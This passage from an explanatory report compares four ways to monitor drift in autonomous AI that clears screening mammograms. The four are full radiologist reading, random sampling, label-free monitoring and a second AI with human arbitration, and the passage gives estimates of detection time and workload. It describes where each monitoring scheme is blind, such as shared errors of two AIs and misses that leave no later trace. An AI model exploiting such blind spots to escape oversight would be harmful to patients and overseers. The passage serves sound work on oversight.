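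A radiologist's judgment also depends on whether earlier mammograms are available for comparison. In Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, two radiologists reviewed mammograms that two AIs had scored in the top 5%, all from women who remained free of cancer for six years. With earlier mammograms to compare, the radiologists called 56 of 60 exams normal. Without them, they called only 35 of another 60 normal, although they knew that none of these women had cancer. A hospital that audits with earlier images one year and without them the next will see a change in results that the AI did not cause.

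Radiologists could still be used to detect drift, because this depends more on consistency than on perfect accuracy. If auditors always find half of the misses, and misses double from 6 to 12 per 10,000 cleared exams, the auditors' count also doubles, from 3 to 6. But they will underestimate the increase if drift adds misses that people also find hard to detect. If auditors catch only 21% of the six new misses, as the Korean radiologists did with the AI's misses, their count rises from 3 to about 4.3, an increase of about 40% when the true number has doubled.

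Consistency also requires that the auditor not know the AI's result. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which doctors with 20 hours of training in how to use AI still lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy when a language model gave them wrong advice.

### Four ways to organise the checking

*Radiologists keep reading everything.* After an FDA workshop in 2020, the chairs of ACR and RSNA, Howard Fleishon and Bruce Haffty, asked the agency to hold off on autonomous AI. They objected that there was no "definable mechanism" for ensuring an algorithm's performance over time, according to Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*. Control charts and audits now provide part of that mechanism. In an informal poll around the debate between Gefter and Jha, 68.4% sided with Gefter against autonomous chest X-ray reading, according to RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*. The Stanford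 radiologist Amy Hong also called AI "a weak soloist", partly because software that writes reports invents findings. Hong expected that fault to disappear soon, so the lack of rules on who is liable for a miss is the more lasting objection.

The strongest reason for radiologists to read every exam is to protect patients, not to measure drift. They can correct many of the AI's misses even if nobody has noticed the drift, while an audit protects only the patients in its sample until it raises an alarm. Seth argues that hospitals would save little by ending full reading, since radiologists' salaries are less than 1% of operating costs. But that argument doesn't help a health service that can't find enough radiologists at any salary.

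A small permanent random sample gives every cleared exam some chance of being read by a human. England's lung screening already checks its human readers this way. *In the Loop, On the Loop, Off the Loop* (Hughes, 2026) describes something similar for autonomous AI, with quality checks in the background and radiologists handling only the exceptions. Hughes compares the radiologist to a senior doctor who supervises trainees without reviewing each of their readings. That works if the senior doctor also looks at a few of the trainees' normal reports, not only the cases they bring.

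Another option is to rely on label-free monitoring and later diagnoses, with no routine reading. Vara's ATMON comes closest to this, since Vara doesn't list re-reading cleared exams among the signals it tracks. Jha's case for autonomy would also support this approach. Jha argues that radiologists don't need to report chest X-rays because doctors no longer use them to make a diagnosis. This is more convincing in a hospital where a sick patient will get a CT anyway than for a GP's patient with a cough, who may go home reassured.

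A second AI could read every exam that the first one clears, and radiologists would settle the disagreements. In RSNA's *Leveraging AI Models to Ease Screening Mammogram Workloads*, the Canadian radiologist Alexandre Cadrin-Chênevert says that several models combined could be more powerful than any single one. Solveig Hofvind, who heads the Norwegian programme, suggests that some cancers on which two AIs agree could go straight to the readers' consensus meeting. Both were discussing cancer detection, but the same arrangement would also work for monitoring the first AI's performance.

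The second AI should not receive the first one's result. Amoei and colleagues describe a trial in which a language model listed all of a doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the doctor, and in 3% when it answered first.

The table compares the four for a large programme whose AI clears 50,000 mammograms a month and misses 6 cancers per 10,000 cleared. The times are how long each takes to detect a doubling of this rate. The second AI is assumed to flag 3.2% of the cleared exams and a fifth of the missed cancers, and radiologists are assumed to recognise 86% of the cancers it flags.

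| Arrangement | Time to notice a doubling | Radiologists' time per month | Diseases covered | Drift it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read every cleared exam | 10 days | 833 hours | Anything a reader can see | New misses that people also overlook |
| Random 5% sample | 6 months | 42 hours | Anything a reader can see | A fault on one scanner or in a rare type of tumour |
| Label-free monitoring and later diagnoses | 3 or 4 years, or about a week if all the scores jump | Almost none | Diseases that doctors later confirm | Misses that leave no later trace |
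| Second AI, with radiologists settling disagreements | 7 weeks | 27 to 133 hours | Only what the second AI can detect | New mistakes that both AIs make |

The range for the second AI depends on how radiologists settle the disagreements. One reader taking a minute for each exam would need 27 hours. Warren and colleagues assume that arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, which gives 133 hours. Their study also suggests that a hospital should keep a record of the flags that radiologists overrule. Of the 93 cancers that the pairs of readers dismissed, 80 were found later, so a hospital could use this record to find out whether its AI or its arbitrators were wrong.

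On these figures, the second AI detects drift faster than the random sample and may require less reading time. But if a scanner upgrade affects both AIs in the same way, the second AI will give no warning. Radiologists could use some of the saved time to read a random sample of the exams that both AIs clear, which might reveal such a fault.

In a small programme that clears 1,000 exams a month, a second AI would take about six and a half years to reveal a doubling of misses. Full reading would take 16 months, but it would protect patients in the meantime. The other arrangements would leave most of the extra misses undiscovered, so a small programme can't rely on them unless it pools its results with others.
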